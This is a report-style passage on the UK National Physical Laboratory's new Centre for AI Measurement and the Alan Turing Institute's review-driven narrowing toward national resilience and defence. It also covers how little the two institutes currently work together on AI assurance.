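The government announced on 29 January 2026 that NPL would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement. The contract notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), values the contract at £10.5 million before VAT over four years from April 2026, or about £2.6 million a year. The department awarded the contract without a competition, and NPL's management company is the only supplier named. The Centre is part of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* puts at £11 million, so the Centre appears to take nearly all of the fund.

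Under the contract, NPL must speed up the creation of tools for testing AI and research evaluation methods, with a focus on highly capable systems. It must also support companies that develop assurance products and coordinate knowledge sharing. Some of these jobs may be hard to combine. Adel and colleagues argue that outside testers are valuable because they have no stake in the result, and a centre that helps a company develop a product is not an ideal judge of it.

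NPL opened a call for evidence in September 2026 to help decide which testing problems the Centre should tackle first. NPL asked about gaps in capability, the barriers to filling them and where public support would help (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). The call focused on technical methods, tools and infrastructure, and closed on 9 October.

The official launch was set for 10 November at NPL's site in Teddington. The programme in NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* included two short talks by NPL scientists on AI measurement protocols, one called "From frameworks to protocols". This suggests that NPL wants to move from general guidance like the life cycle to procedures that different laboratories can repeat and compare.

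No one has announced a formal role for the Turing in the Centre. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, named DSIT, the AI Security Institute (the government's body for testing advanced AI), regulators, industry and international partners among those the Centre would bring together. Neither Horton nor NPL, in its own announcement, mentioned the Turing. The launch programme did list one Turing scientist, Christopher Burr, on a panel about the measurement science behind AI assurance, with an NPL chair and speakers from three other organisations.

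### The Turing's change of remit

While NPL was gaining a new centre, the Turing was under pressure to do fewer things. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'* traces the pressure to 2024, when a panel commissioned by EPSRC concluded that the institute needed reform to keep its level of funding. That year, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes EPSRC, agreed a five-year package of £100 million.

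In July 2025 the government called on the institute to narrow its focus, with defence and national security at the centre. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, was concerned about its strategy. Jean Innes, the chief executive, stepped down that year after these concerns and reports of staff unrest. In its report for 2024–25, the Alan Turing Institute (2025) still described a broad public purpose, with benefits for public servants, scientists, critical industries and citizens.

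UKRI published its review of the institute over the Easter weekend of 2026. According to the summary, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the panel found clear evidence of scientific excellence but judged that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core", better governance, and the return of external scientific advice. It also told the institute to agree a value-for-money framework with EPSRC, which suggests the two had no agreed way of judging this before. The summary doesn't explain how the panel reached its own verdict.

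The institute had launched a transformation programme shortly before the review came out. Its chair, Doug Gurr, left around the same time to chair the Competition and Markets Authority, and George Williamson became chief executive in May. Williamson had run the government unit that builds devices for the UK's intelligence agencies. UKRI wanted the institute to submit a plan by September for independent assessment, but no published copy has been found.

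Williamson has at least made the direction clear. *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that "national resilience" would be the main focus, from guarding critical systems to spotting state-backed disinformation. It also included the suggestion that the institute could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. "Resilience" is broader than "defence" and could cover power stations, hospitals and air traffic control.

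### Trustworthy AI under the new remit

Research on trustworthy AI seems likely to continue at the Turing in a narrower form. Burr leads a theme called Trustworthy and Assured AI, which covers how to build AI for critical infrastructure from limited, measurable parts and how to keep claims about a system true while it runs. He also founded a free software platform for building assurance cases, structured arguments that a system meets its goals.

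Other recent work at the Turing fits the new mission. In *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, a study with Imperial College London, Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) examined what limits the supply of and demand for assurance services. WiredGov reported that the government also worked with the Turing on research into the skills AI auditors need.

The outlook for standards is less clear. None of the main recommendations in UKRI's summary mentions standards or the Hub. The Hub's work with small companies and consumer groups is harder to justify under a security mission than safety research for air traffic control. Florian Ostmann, who led the Hub at the Turing, has also left. However, nobody appears to have announced that the Turing will cut the work, and standards for AI in critical infrastructure would suit the new remit.

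The Turing's change of remit matters to NPL because NPL's position paper said it would need partners, and the Turing's researchers on ethics and public policy were an obvious choice. If the Turing concentrates on security, it may give their work less priority. NPL has hired some people with Turing experience. Ana Alania, who manages its AI programme, was a research manager in the Turing's public policy programme. James Adams, who came from the Turing's finance and economics programme, works on NPL's tests of facial recognition for the police, which measure how performance varies between demographic groups. These are ordinary career moves and don't amount to collaboration between the institutes.

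Outside the Hub, Burr's place on the launch panel is the only current link found between the two institutes. No joint project, contract or shared post since 2023 was found, although papers with authors from both may well exist. The most natural opening for joint work is Burr's DARTER project on air traffic control. DARTER is the first part of a shared testing facility that Burr's theme is building, where people who make, run, regulate or study AI systems will be able to check them against measurable results. This is close to what the government is paying NPL to support, but the project description in NPL's launch programme doesn't mention NPL as a partner.
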